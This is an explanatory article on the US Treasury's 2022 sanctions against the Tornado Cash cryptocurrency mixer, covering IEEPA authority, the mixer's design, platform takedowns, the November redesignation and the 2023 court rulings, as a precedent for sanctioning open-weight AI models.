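# The Tornado Cash sanctions as a precedent for sanctioning published software and AI model weights

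## How US sanctions work and what Tornado Cash is

Tornado Cash is an open-source program on the Ethereum blockchain that lets people move cryptocurrency without leaving a public trail from sender to recipient. In August 2022 the US Treasury put it on its main sanctions list, which consists mostly of people, companies and ships. The listing raised the unusual question of whether a government can sanction software that has already been published. In July 2026 the Treasury Secretary raised the same question for AI by threatening sanctions over models whose files anyone can download. The answer depends largely on the wording of a 1977 statute and on which parts of Tornado Cash can still be changed.

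### From a declared emergency to the sanctions list

Nearly all current US sanctions programmes trace back to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), according to K2 Integrity, a compliance consultancy. IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in 1917 to control commerce with wartime enemies and extended in the 1930s to peacetime emergencies. Congress wrote IEEPA to limit the powers that presidents had drawn from the older act, according to Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service report. By January 2024, presidents had nonetheless declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA. Of these, 39 were still in effect, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Early sanctions targeted foreign states and governments, but later ones increasingly targeted individuals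 and groups, including people whom the government accused of hacking.

Before using IEEPA's powers, the President must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States and declare a national emergency over it, as Chief Justice Roberts explained in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). To impose sanctions, the President then issues an executive order that describes a kind of conduct and freezes the property of whoever engages in it. The order leaves it to the Treasury to decide who fits that description, and the Treasury delegates the decision to its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). OFAC also writes the detailed regulations and adds the names to its List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (the SDN list). Lawyers call this last step designation.

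OFAC needed no new statute or executive order to sanction Tornado Cash, an anonymity program, in 2022. It relied on two orders that President Obama had signed (OFAC, *FAQ 1076*). Executive Order 13694, of April 2015, covers malicious hacking from abroad and anyone who gives it material support. The first version of OFAC's cyber regulations dates from 31 December 2015 (OFAC, 2022). Executive Order 13722, of March 2016, covers support for the government of North Korea, and a separate statute on North Korea gives the President the same blocking powers.

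### What blocking forbids and what a breach costs

A designation blocks the listed party's property. OFAC's *Prohibited transactions*, the core rule of the cyber regulations, covers any such property that is in the United States or in the possession or control of a US person, meaning a citizen, a permanent resident, a US company or anyone in the United States. Nobody may transfer, pay out, export, withdraw or otherwise deal in blocked property without a licence from OFAC. Property in someone else's name is also blocked if the listed party has an interest in it.

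Blocking freezes property without changing who owns it. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* treats confiscation as a separate power, which the President can use only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked. A bank that finds it holds a listed company's account therefore freezes the money and reports it. Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* advised the firm's clients in 2022 to avoid any direct or indirect interaction with Tornado Cash without a licence, and to block and report any of its property that came into their possession. Blocking works best when someone holds the property and will obey an order to freeze it.

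Civil liability is strict, so OFAC need not prove fault or intent, according to Willkie's *Sanctions the US perspective* (2024). People can owe a penalty even if they had no reason to know that they were breaking the rules, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*, a guide for practitioners. On a blockchain, anyone can send coins to any address, and the recipient cannot refuse them. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the appeals court opinion that decided the users' challenge to the listing, Willett (2024) pointed out that some people might become liable whenever a stranger sent them money through Tornado Cash, even without their knowledge.

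Even a small transaction can bring a large penalty. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1705, the maximum civil penalty is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC (2025) raised the fixed amount to $377,700 from 15 January 2025 to account for inflation, and that amount still applies in December 2026. The yearly adjustment depends on the October price index, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not produce for 2025 because of a government shutdown. Vought (2026) therefore told agencies to keep their 2025 levels in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memorandum from the White House budget office.

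A forbidden payment of $1,000 can thus cost up to $377,700 per violation, and one of $5 million up to $10 million. If a party reports its own breach and the case is not egregious, OFAC's guidelines set a starting penalty of half the transaction's value, capped at $188,850. Only a wilful breach is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Since April 2024 the government has had ten years to bring either a civil or a criminal case. Civil penalties are probably the greater worry for a volunteer programmer or a small website, because an honest mistake can trigger them.

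### Three conditions in the statute

Under 50 U.S.C. § 1702(a)(1)(B), the President may "investigate", "regulate" and "prevent or prohibit", among other powers, a long list of acts that includes acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting property. The President may therefore forbid nearly anything a person could do with a thing, but only if it is "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

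The later dispute over Tornado Cash turned on three conditions drawn from these words and from the orders and regulations under them.

1. There must be a foreign country, national or other person. OFAC's *FAQ 1095* gives "person" a wide sense that takes in individuals, partnerships, associations, corporations, groups and other organisations.
2. There must be property. IEEPA contains no definition of the word. OFAC's regulations do, in a list that Levin, McDonald and colleagues reprint in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. The list starts with money, cheques and bullion, goes on through ships, patents and copyrights to services and contracts "of any nature whatsoever", and closes with any other property, tangible or intangible.
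3. The foreign party must have an interest in that property.

A Russian company on the sanctions list with a dollar account in New York clearly meets all three conditions, so courts seldom had to consider them separately. But property and interest are easy to confuse. A foreign publisher that sells *Hamlet* owns its printed stock and earns money from the play, yet nobody owns the play's words. Earning money from something is some evidence of an interest in it, but does not by itself make it property.

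Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury and disputed every condition, arguing that Tornado Cash was not a foreign national or person, that its unchangeable programs were not property, and that it could have no interest in them. In November 2024 the appeals court ruled for the users solely because the programs were not property, and it did not decide the other two points. Willett notes that OFAC never claimed North Korea had made, owned or controlled the software, only that North Korean hackers had passed money through it. The foreign interest therefore had to belong to Tornado Cash itself, so OFAC needed to identify an organisation behind the program.

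The Supreme Court also read IEEPA closely in *Learning Resources*, a tariff case decided in February 2026. Six of the nine justices held that the statute's words "regulate" and "importation" do not give the President power to impose tariffs. The decision does not affect ordinary sanctions, and Roberts gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the statute's verbs authorize. But if a President applies IEEPA to a new kind of object, judges will probably ask what its words ordinarily mean. The statute's informational-materials exemption also expressly bars the President from regulating trade in publications and similar materials.

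### How the mixer works

Ethereum is a public ledger that permanently records the amount of every payment and the addresses of the sender and recipient. Addresses carry no names, but anyone who connects an address to a person can also see that person's other payments from it. Kevin Vitale, one of the six users who sued, began using Tornado Cash after learning that someone had linked his cryptocurrency activity to his physical address. Tyler Almeida used it to donate to the Ukrainian war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would otherwise trace the donation to him.

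Programs of this type are known as mixers, and thieves also want the privacy they provide. According to figures Willett cites, nearly a quarter of the funds sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to money laundering. North Korea put more than 65 percent of its illicit cryptocurrency through mixers in 2021, up from 21 percent in 2019, and used the proceeds to pay for its weapons programmes.

Ethereum has two kinds of account, wallets and smart contracts. Whoever has a wallet's secret key controls the wallet. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain at its own address, and it runs when a user sends it a transaction. Every transaction requires a fee, called gas, paid in Ethereum's currency, Ether (ETH). Some smart contracts are mutable, meaning that a person or group can change them. Others are immutable, meaning that nobody can change or remove them. A mutable contract can be made immutable,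 but this can't be undone.

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts uploaded in 2019 by a group of contributors including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov. Its central contracts are pools, each of which accepts a fixed amount of one currency. Willett uses the 100 ETH pool as an example. A user sends exactly 100 ETH from a wallet to the pool's address and receives a secret key, which works like a password. Later the user presents the key and names a second wallet. The pool contract checks the key and sends 100 ETH to that wallet without anyone else's involvement. The ledger shows the deposit from one address and the withdrawal to another, but no link between them.

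Mixing doesn't hide a user who is alone in the pool. If there is only one deposit of 100 ETH and one withdrawal of 100 ETH, any onlooker can match them. If five people have each deposited 100 ETH, a withdrawal could belong to any of them, and a blind guess has a one in five chance of being right. With thousands of depositors, a blind guess will almost certainly be wrong. Because the deposits are equal, the amount gives no clue. Privacy depends on how many people use the pool, so an honest donor who deposits 100 ETH also makes it harder to trace a thief's money through it.

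The second wallet needs Ether to pay the gas fee for the withdrawal, but funding it from the first wallet would link the two wallets on the public record again. The developers addressed this by adding relayers, intermediaries who pay the gas and deduct its cost, plus a fee, from the withdrawal. In Willett's simplified example, the gas costs 1 ETH and the relayer charges 2 ETH, so 97 ETH reach the second wallet. The relayer never has custody of the user's money, because the pool contract sends withdrawals only to the wallet the user named.

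Until 2020, the developers could change the pool contracts. They gave up that control in what they called a "trusted setup ceremony", with more than 1,100 participants. The ceremony left at least twenty contracts immutable, including the pools. After that, the developers had no more control over the pools than anyone else and could not change them, take them down or stop anyone from using them.

Other parts could still be changed. After the ceremony, the developers announced a tradable crypto token called TORN and a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose members vote with their tokens. To vote, a holder must lock TORN in a "governance" contract, which is mutable. About 1.5 million tokens were in circulation when Willett wrote, and most holders had never locked any. Voters can start new projects and change certain optional features, but they cannot control the pools.

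A mutable registry of relayers links the TORN token to the mixer's traffic. Anyone can join the registry by staking a set amount of TORN. For most withdrawals through a relayer, the registry collects a fee from the relayer and pays it to holders who have locked their tokens. This is the only flow of money from the mixer to token holders that Willett describes, and it bypasses the pool contracts. Some users withdraw without a relayer. The best candidates for an owner, or for someone who profits, are therefore people connected to the registry and the governance contract, which are separate from the code that mixes the money.

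### Text, program and group

The name "Tornado Cash" can refer to the source code, the deployed program or the people behind them, and people debating the sanctions often switch between these meanings.

The source code is text that people can read, copy or print in a textbook, and posting a copy on a website moves no money. In September 2022, the Treasury told US persons that they could copy the code, post it online and teach it, "absent additional facts", as reported in The Block's *Treasury says sanctions on Tornado Cash don't stop people from sharing code*. EFF, a digital-rights group that had written to OFAC on behalf of a professor, acknowledged in *Update Tornado Cash* (2023) that the guidance relieved some of its most critical concerns, but complained that others remained.

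The deployed program is the code running at particular addresses on Ethereum. If every website deleted the source code, the pools would still accept deposits. A programmer could also use the source code to deploy a second mixer at a new address, which would be a different program from the one on the sanctions list.

The group is the hardest of the three to define. It might mean the original developers, the DAO's voters, all holders of TORN, or some mixture. OFAC described Tornado Cash as an entity organised through its DAO. Crowell & Moring disagreed at the time, contrasting it with Blender.io, another mixer, and calling Tornado Cash a software application and "not an entity". K2 Integrity likewise distinguishes it from mixers run by a person or company, which are in effect unlicensed money businesses. Prosecutors could charge the developers as individuals, but it is much harder for OFAC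 to show that the developers and token holders together formed an organisation with its own property.

A government has different measures for these objects. It can put a person or group on a sanctions list, or try to block a running program. It can also forbid dealings in a file, such as downloading, hosting or paying for a copy, or forbid publication outright. Legal authority for one measure does not necessarily cover another. In its September 2022 guidance, for example, the Treasury kept the ban on using the mixer but left people free to publish its code.

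### Model weights and open-weight release

An AI model that writes text or software consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers, sometimes more than a trillion, set during training. A comparatively short program combines these numbers with a user's input to compute the output. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can cut off a customer or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download, usually under a licence that sets some conditions. Each download is a complete copy that runs without the developer's help, given enough hardware. The developer can release a new version but cannot recall, alter or switch off the copies on other people's machines. In this respect, a released model resembles the Tornado Cash pools after 2020. But the pools run by themselves at a public address, while weights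 are an inert file, closer to source code, until someone loads them onto a computer. That person controls the copy and can delete it.

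## 2022: Treasury lists the mixer and platforms remove its code

OFAC put Tornado Cash on the SDN list on 8 August 2022. It had listed one mixer before, Blender.io, in May, but Crowell & Moring counted Tornado Cash as the first "non-entity software protocol" that OFAC had designated. Circle wrote in *Uncharted* (2022) on 9 August that the cryptocurrency addresses on earlier lists had belonged to individual wallets or centralised services. Circle issues USDC, a digital token that it redeems for one dollar, and was one of several companies that had to decide within hours what the listing required of them.

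### One entity and 38 addresses

OFAC's formal notice was laid out like an entry for a company. Published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, it named a single entity, Tornado Cash, and gave its founding year (2019), its website (tornado.cash) and 38 Ethereum addresses (OFAC 2022). The notice has 45 address entries, but seven are repeats, six of them addresses that OFAC listed once for Ether and again for USDC. In the appeals court's opinion, Willett described the 38 as 37 smart contracts, at least twenty of them immutable, and one address for donations.

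OFAC named no people. It listed two aliases, Tornado Cash Classic and Tornado Cash Nova, which EFF pointed out are variants of the software. Nova was a test version that apparently handled no more than 1 ETH per transaction. Apart from the founding year, nearly every detail in the entry described code or a website. OFAC did not explain who belonged to the organisation. LexBlog's *OFAC Takes Action Against Virtual Currency Tornado Cash* listed the candidates: the co-founders, the people who had jointly controlled a shared wallet before they disbanded, whoever ran the website and the Twitter account, the holders of TORN tokens, and the DAO, which had recently held a vote with only 12 participants.

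In August OFAC relied only on Executive Order 13694, which covers foreign hacking. OFAC accused Tornado Cash of supporting hacking that seriously threatened US security or the economy and involved a large theft, but not of hacking anyone itself.

Brian Nelson, the Treasury under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, complained in the U.S. Treasury (2022) press release that Tornado Cash had "repeatedly failed to impose effective controls" against laundering. That complaint makes sense only if somebody could have imposed controls, and nobody had been able to change the pools since 2020. The developers could still have changed the project's website and some of the secondary contracts, so the complaint was fair for those parts of the system, but a thief who knew how to send transactions straight to the pools would have avoided any controls added there.

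### How much of the $7 billion was criminal

Treasury said users had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019, and it itemised the proceeds of three thefts. The Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking team that OFAC had sanctioned in 2019, sent more than $455 million through the mixer after a March 2022 theft that was the largest known in cryptocurrency at the time. More than $96 million came from the Harmony Bridge theft of 24 June, and at least $7.8 million from the Nomad theft of 2 August, six days before the listing. These amounts add up to about $559 million, or 8 percent of the $7 billion.

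In *Tornado Cash and collateral damage*, published on the Linux news site LWN, Edge (2022) noted that people commonly gave Treasury's $7 billion laundering figure as the total of all Tornado Cash transactions. Treasury had apparently counted every deposit as laundering, including the donations and savings of law-abiding users. The law firm Freshfields summarised the accusation more carefully in *OFAC Redesignates "Tornado Cash" as US Regulators Continue Targeting Virtual Currency*, describing the $7 billion as the amount that "passed through" the mixer, much of it from illicit actors.

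Two other figures give a rough idea of the criminal share. In a later account of its arguments to a court, EFF said that about one-third of actual uses were allegedly illegal. The analytics firm Chainalysis, which EFF had cited earlier, put the illicit share for mixers in general at 23 percent in 2022, up from 12 percent in 2021. If between 23 percent and one-third of the dollars in Tornado Cash were criminal, the total would be about $1.6 billion to $2.3 billion. Both figures are poor measures of that total, because Chainalysis covered all mixers and could count only the addresses it had already identified, and EFF's third may refer to the number of transactions instead of their value.

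The $7 billion is best read as total volume. The smaller amount is still very large, and the $455 million from one North Korean theft would probably have been enough to meet the order's requirement of a significant threat. But the choice of figure affects how much lawful use OFAC appears to have prohibited, from hardly any on Treasury's figure to about two uses in three on EFF's.

### What the platforms did and what the order required

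US persons had to freeze and report any Tornado Cash property and, according to the press release, stop supplying funds, goods or services to Tornado Cash or for its benefit. A US company therefore had to drop Tornado Cash as a customer, but it had no general duty to drop other customers who had written code for the project or received money from it.

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, is the website where most open-source projects store and collaborate on their code. On 8 August, within hours of the announcement, the Tornado Cash account there returned a "page not found" error, according to Bloomberg News' *Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash’s Accounts Are Disabled After US Sanctions* (2022). Roman Semenov, a Tornado Cash founder, said GitHub had also suspended his personal account, and asked on Twitter, "Is writing an open source code illegal now?" CryptoPotato's *Researchers Reupload Sanctioned Tornado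 Cash Code on GitHub* reported that three contributors lost their accounts, though EFF later counted two.

A GitHub spokesperson told Bloomberg that trade laws require the company to restrict listed parties and anyone who "may be using GitHub on behalf of blocked parties". This is a reasonable reading of the order for the project's own account, because OFAC had listed something called Tornado Cash, an account of that name was a GitHub customer, and hosting is a service. Edge thought GitHub may have had no choice about the repository.

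Suspending the contributors' personal accounts is harder to justify, because it went further than the order clearly required. No individual was on the list. GitHub could argue that the developers were acting for the listed organisation, but OFAC had not yet said who belonged to it. Edge also pointed out that the contributors probably had other projects on GitHub, unrelated to the mixer, which would have become unavailable too.

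GitHub enforced a ban on certain customers but did not try to remove every copy of the code. Copies of the repository made by other users, known as forks, stayed online, according to CryptoPotato. The official version and its authors' contributions were gone, however, so only unofficial copies remained, with no developers to vouch for them.

The project's website went offline on 8 August, and emails to the founders bounced from disabled accounts. Google, the domain's registrar, did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment. OFAC's listing included tornado.cash, so a US company that supplied the project's domain name or hosting would have had to stop. The mixer could run without either. Tom Robinson, co-founder of the analytics firm Elliptic, told Bloomberg that anyone with a wallet could still use the contracts, and supporters were already posting links to copies of the code and website.

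Unlike Ether, USDC has an issuer that can freeze it at any address. Centre, the consortium that managed USDC and included Circle, froze at least 75,000 USDC on 8 August, the day of the listing, according to The Block's *Circle freezes USDC funds in Tornado Cash's US Treasury-sanctioned wallets*. One of the frozen addresses was the mixer's USDC pool. Circle also blocked transfers between its customers' accounts and the listed addresses.

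Circle maintained that the law required all this, and it had good grounds, because OFAC had marked six of the addresses as holding USDC. But the money in the pool came from depositors who had never been on any sanctions list. Blocking requires that the sanctioned party have an interest in the property, and it is far from clear that Tornado Cash had an interest in a stranger's deposit. Circle could hardly have acted on that doubt, because OFAC had published the exact address and Circle faced strict liability if it guessed wrong. The company complied but objected, writing that a shutdown of USDC "across an entire open source protocol appears flawed".

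On 9 August, Infura and Alchemy cut off the Tornado Cash website's interface. Both companies run computers connected to Ethereum, which websites can use to read the blockchain and send transactions instead of running their own. Bill Hughes, a lawyer at Infura's parent company ConsenSys, said in The Block's *Infura and Alchemy are now blocking access to Tornado Cash* (2022) that Tornado Cash had been an Infura client until the day before and that ConsenSys, as a US company, was "required to terminate those accounts".

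Infura's case is among the clearest in the affair because it was supplying a service directly to the listed party and stopped. It apparently did nothing more. The Block reported that users could still reach the contracts by typing commands instead of using the website.

**Front ends, mid-August.** Aave, Uniswap and Balancer are financial protocols that, like Tornado Cash, run as smart contracts. Most people use them through websites, called front ends, whose operators can block particular wallets. After the listing, somebody began sending small, unsolicited sums from Tornado Cash to prominent people, a practice known as dusting, apparently to mock the authorities.

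The front ends then blocked some of the recipients. In Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash ‘Dust Attack’*, Aave explained that its data came from the analytics firm TRM Labs, which flagged every wallet that had dealt with the mixer since the sanctions, including the dusted ones. Aave took responsibility for the errors, since its own front end was set to act on these flags, and corrected the problem.

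OFAC had not required this. Edge believed that receiving such a payment technically broke the sanctions, but the recipients were not on the SDN list and the rest of their money did not belong to Tornado Cash. Uniswap had blocked 253 addresses by 20 August, according to The Block's *Uniswap has blocked 253 crypto addresses related to stolen funds or sanctions* (2022). That total is limited evidence of the listing's effect, because it covers four months of screening, mostly before the listing, and includes addresses blocked for links to stolen funds.

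**Tether, 24 August.** Tether, the Hong Kong company that issued the largest dollar token at the time, did not freeze the listed addresses. In the *Fortune* article *Tether ignores Treasury's sanction of Tornado Cash*, Schwartz (2022) found two listed addresses that still held Tether tokens, one with about $289,000 and the other with $7,300. The company replied that it was not a US person, did not operate in the United States and had received no instruction from OFAC. It said that freezing addresses on its own initiative could be "highly disruptive and reckless". In its own statement, Tether added that it froze the accounts of direct customers whose names matched a sanctions list and refused to send funds to sanctioned addresses.

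Specialists disputed Tether's legal position. Yaya Fanusie of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Schwartz that OFAC would regard Tether as under US jurisdiction because it served US companies. Miller Whitehouse-Levine of the DeFi Education Fund, an industry group that opposed the listing, agreed that a foreign company can be responsible for helping US persons break sanctions. Tether's refusal shows that issuers with nearly identical technical powers could reach opposite conclusions from the same notice.

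Some firms did more than they had to, partly because of the penalty structure. A company can be fined for wrongly keeping a customer, without any proof of fault, but it usually loses only a little business and goodwill by wrongly dropping one. OFAC had also encouraged caution in its wider guidance. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About OFAC Sanctioning Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), a law firm's briefing, says OFAC advised that an unlisted address could pose a risk if it shared a wallet with a listed one, and suggested that companies consider analytics tools to find such links. Companies had little other guidance for the first five weeks. Ari Redbord, a former Treasury official who worked for TRM Labs, told Schwartz that they were deciding "without a ton of guidance from regulators".

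### Matthew Green republishes the code

By mid-August the debate had shifted from money to publishing code. On 12 August Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of Tornado Cash's developers, and many programmers feared that writing code for such a project had become a crime. The same day, Circle warned in *OFAC’s Designation of Tornado Cash* (2022) that software and GitHub repositories "may become collateral damage" of national security policy.

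Around 22 August, Matthew Green, who teaches applied cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, created a new GitHub organisation and posted a fork of the deleted repositories there, with EFF as his legal representative. He had used the code in his research and in classes on privacy technology. Other copies existed, and Green acknowledged that his was a copy of somebody else's, but he wanted the code to stay "easily-accessible on a major site like GitHub", as he wrote in a post that Bitcoinist reproduced. Unlike an anonymous uploader, a named professor with lawyers could also press for an answer on whether publication was allowed.

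EFF argued that neither Green nor GitHub violated the sanctions by hosting an independent copy of the code, and that the First Amendment protects publishing code. It also argued that the harm came from transfers of money, and that removing a copy from GitHub did nothing to stop North Korea from using the mixer, because the compiled program would keep running on Ethereum whether or not Green published the source code.

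A possible reply to the practical argument is that publishing source code is sometimes relevant to enforcement, because the code can help people build a new mixer or repair the parts of an old one that still need maintenance. But this reply is stronger against active development than against a static copy for students, and other static copies were already easy to find.

EFF wrote to OFAC asking what it had meant to sanction, since the August notice did not distinguish between the code, the running program and the people behind them. Other critics thought the notice was clear enough and objected to its content. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, OFAC had sanctioned "the code itself". If that had been right, Green's repository would probably have violated the sanctions. EFF's reading was more cautious and turned out to be closer to OFAC's.

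### OFAC answers and GitHub restores the repository

OFAC never gave EFF a substantive reply. Instead, on 13 September, 36 days after the listing, it published answers to frequently asked questions. FAQ 1076 kept the ban on transactions with Tornado Cash but left US persons free to interact with the code itself, for example by copying, publishing, discussing or teaching it.

US persons could also visit archived versions of the project's website, and the site itself if it came back. In other answers, OFAC addressed dusting and said that people whose money was stuck in the pools could apply for a licence to withdraw it. Crowdfund Insider's *US Department of Treasury, Office of Foreign Assets Control, Posts FAQ* described this as a possible way to recover the funds if depositors were willing to give OFAC all the information it demanded. People who had used the mixer to keep a payment private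 would then have to disclose it to OFAC.

EFF judged that OFAC's answer on source code made legal action against Green very unlikely. But OFAC's examples all concerned the existing code, and EFF complained that they left out further development and reuse, such as using part of the Tornado Cash code in a different mixer. OFAC also did not say which "additional facts" would cancel the permission.

If a US programmer finds a bug in the relayer registry and posts a correction, posting the text is permitted. But if the DAO adopts the correction, OFAC might regard the work as a service for the benefit of a blocked organisation. A lawyer could argue either side, and a volunteer would probably stop contributing. The FAQ answers were also only guidance, which OFAC could revise at any time. Orrick (2022) reported that OFAC amended three of them, including FAQ 1076, within two months.

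GitHub responded to the September answers by partly restoring the project's repositories and the contributors' accounts. Preston Van Loon, an Ethereum developer and one of the six users who sued the Treasury, reported the change, according to ForkLog's *GitHub partially unblocked Tornado Cash code repositories*. The repositories were read-only, so anyone could view and copy the code, but the developers could not use GitHub to change it. Van Loon called this progress and urged GitHub to lift the remaining restrictions.

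When GitHub restored the code as read-only, it allowed the copying and reading that OFAC had expressly permitted. OFAC had not made clear whether people with ties to the listed organisation could develop the code, and GitHub continued to prevent them from doing so. This suggests that GitHub had removed the code because it was unsure of the law. EFF blamed that uncertainty on OFAC, which had made "no attempt to distinguish between all of the things called Tornado Cash". EFF also noted that even a company as large and "well-lawyered" as Microsoft had thought a complete takedown necessary. If OFAC had published FAQ 1076 with the listing, GitHub might still have frozen the project's account, but it would have had little reason to hide the code.

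### Treasury replaces the listing in November

On 8 November OFAC simultaneously removed Tornado Cash from the SDN list and relisted it. The August designation was no longer operative, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Designates DPRK Weapons Representatives* (2022), a press release mainly about two men who had arranged transport for North Korea's weapons programmes. Williams, in *OFAC Reframes Designation of Cryptocurrency Mixer as National Security Issue*, called this a rare step. The new press release and OFAC's formal notice (2022) differed from the August documents in several ways.

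| | August 2022 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive Order 13694 (hacking) | Executive Orders 13694 (hacking) and 13722 (North Korea) |
| Aliases | Tornado Cash Classic and Tornado Cash Nova | None |
| Ethereum addresses | 38 | 90, of which 37 were on the August list and 53 were new |
| What Tornado Cash is | A mixer that operates on the Ethereum blockchain | An entity that provides mixing services through smart contracts |
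| Who belongs to it | No explanation | The founders, other developers and the DAO |
| Amounts | More than $7 billion in total, and three thefts | The same three thefts, with no total |

Willett mentions 53 addresses in connection with the November designation, which is the number that OFAC added. The full list was longer.

The most important change was Treasury's description of the software. In August it had written about Tornado Cash as if the sanctioned party were the mixer itself, which received transactions, mixed them and sent them on. In November Treasury described the sanctioned party as an organisation that used the smart contracts to govern itself, provide mixing services, attract users and "facilitate the financial gain of its users and developers".

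OFAC described the organisation's membership in a new answer, FAQ 1095, which WorldECR's *OFAC clarifies definition of designated ‘Tornado Cash person’* reprints. One part was the founders and other developers, who had launched the service, built new features, created the DAO and promoted the platform. The other was the DAO, which voted on the developers' features and implemented them. OFAC added that it had not designated any founder, developer, DAO member or user as an individual.

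Treasury said it redesignated Tornado Cash to take account of "additional information" and to add North Korea as a ground. Outside lawyers saw the change as a defence against legal challenges. Peter van Valkenburgh, research director of the cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center, had argued that Tornado Cash did not meet IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest in property. According to Blockworks' *Tornado Cash Redesignation*, the new FAQ was Treasury's answer to that argument. Gershberg, in *OFAC Redesignates Privacy-Enhancing Virtual Currency Protocol*, likewise read it as a response to critics who denied that Tornado Cash was an entity. An editor's note on OFAC's FAQ 1095 links both the FAQ and the redesignation to a lawsuit whose plaintiffs argued, among other things, that a software program cannot be a "person".

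The lawyers' explanation is convincing because the changes fit IEEPA's conditions so well. A group of founders, developers and voters fits the term "person" better than a set of contracts does. If the group uses the contracts to make money, OFAC can argue that the group has an interest in them. The order on North Korea tied the listing to a second declared emergency and to a hostile government, and courts tend to be reluctant to second-guess the President on such matters. None of this required new facts about the mixer, whose workings had mostly been public since 2020.

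Williams described the new listing as more narrowly aimed at North Korea's use of the mixer. Treasury's reasons were narrower, but the sanctions were broader. OFAC more than doubled the number of addresses, and Treasury now warned that foreign banks could face restrictions on their US accounts if they knowingly handled significant transactions for Tornado Cash. OFAC's new theory, that an organisation owned or profited from the contracts, also had an obvious weak point. OFAC had listed none of the organisation's members, and its account of their shared property relied on programs that they could no longer control.

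The redesignation did not change the position on source code that OFAC had set out in its September answers. OFAC amended FAQ 1076 on the same day, but the passage that allows copying, publishing and teaching the code was still there when EFF quoted it in April 2023. OFAC never formally banned anyone from publishing the code in 2022, but the official repository was missing from its main host for at least five weeks.

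## 2023: two trial courts side with Treasury

In 2023 two federal trial judges accepted Treasury's revised account of Tornado Cash as an organisation that made money from its contracts. On 17 August Robert Pitman ruled against the six users in an *Order* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas. T. Kent Wetherell II, a judge in northern Florida, ruled against the policy group Coin Center and three individuals on 30 October. Neither judge held a trial, because in a suit of this kind the judge reviews the agency's file to decide whether its decision was lawful and supported by enough evidence.

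Both judges ruled on whether Tornado Cash was an entity that OFAC could list and whether it had an interest in the contracts, two questions the appeals court later left undecided in the Texas case. They also rejected the constitutional objections.

### Who sued and why

The six users sued on 8 September 2022. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, backed their case, according to No BS Bitcoin's *Coin Center's Tornado Cash OFAC Sanctions Lawsuit Dismissed*. Preston Van Loon said he could no longer withdraw thousands of dollars in Ether from the mixer, according to Fortune's *Coinbase employees and Ethereum backers sue U.S. Treasury over Tornado Cash sanctions* (2022). His brother Joseph had planned to use Tornado Cash to pay privately for a node, a computer that helps run Ethereum. Tyler Almeida, a security analyst at Coinbase, had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine.

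Almeida, Preston Van Loon and Nate Welch had Ether stuck in a pool. They argued at first that the government had deprived them of it without legal process, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. Their lawyers did not pursue the claim, and Pitman treated it as abandoned. The case therefore left open what the government owed to lawful users whose deposits were in the pools on the day of the listing.

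Coin Center and three co-plaintiffs sued on 12 October 2022. Coin Center received cryptocurrency donations, some from people who used Tornado Cash to keep their support private. According to Coin Center's *Complaint* (2022), Patrick O'Sullivan, a software developer in Florida, wanted to use the mixer because his employer paid him in cryptocurrency and the public could easily track his transactions. David Hoffman, an investor in New York, had received an unsolicited payment through the mixer after the listing and worried about liability.

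The fourth plaintiff, a human-rights advocate, sued as "John Doe" because he feared that Russian agents would harm him and his family. Since April 2022 he had organised donations that paid for helmets, drones and vehicles for Ukraine's front line. Every donor sent money through Tornado Cash to a dedicated account, so observers could not identify them. Doe said that donations stopped after the listing and that no alternative tool was private or secure enough on its own.

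The Florida plaintiffs disputed the listing of only 29 of the roughly 90 addresses, those of the unchangeable contracts, according to No BS Bitcoin. In their original complaint, they also had not challenged the listing of addresses that somebody could still control.

### The founders, developers and DAO as an entity

Pitman treated Tornado Cash as an association, one of the kinds of "person" that OFAC can list. He gave "association" its ordinary dictionary meaning, a body of people who have combined for a common purpose. OFAC therefore had to show that Tornado Cash consisted of a group of individuals that furthered a common purpose, but it did not have to produce an agreement between them.

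Pitman found enough evidence of both. The founders and developers did research and published code, while the DAO decided on deployments and changes to the protocol. Through this structure, Tornado Cash advertised jobs, kept a fund to pay important contributors and set up a system for paying relayers. He concluded that the founders, the developers and the DAO had combined to develop, promote and govern Tornado Cash.

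In *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, the users' lawyers, Ainsworth, Shanmugam, Lipshutz and colleagues (2023), argued that OFAC had defined the group too broadly by treating everyone who held a TORN token as a member. They said that holding a token proved nothing about a person's purpose, because some people held TORN purely as an investment and a stranger could send tokens to someone who had never asked for them. A DAO vote needed a quorum of only 25,000 tokens, less than 2 percent of the total.

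Pitman compared the passive holders to shareholders who never vote, whose indifference does not stop a company from existing. The lawyers had already objected that a company exists because it has completed the legal formalities, whatever its shareholders intend, while an informal association depends on its members' common purpose.

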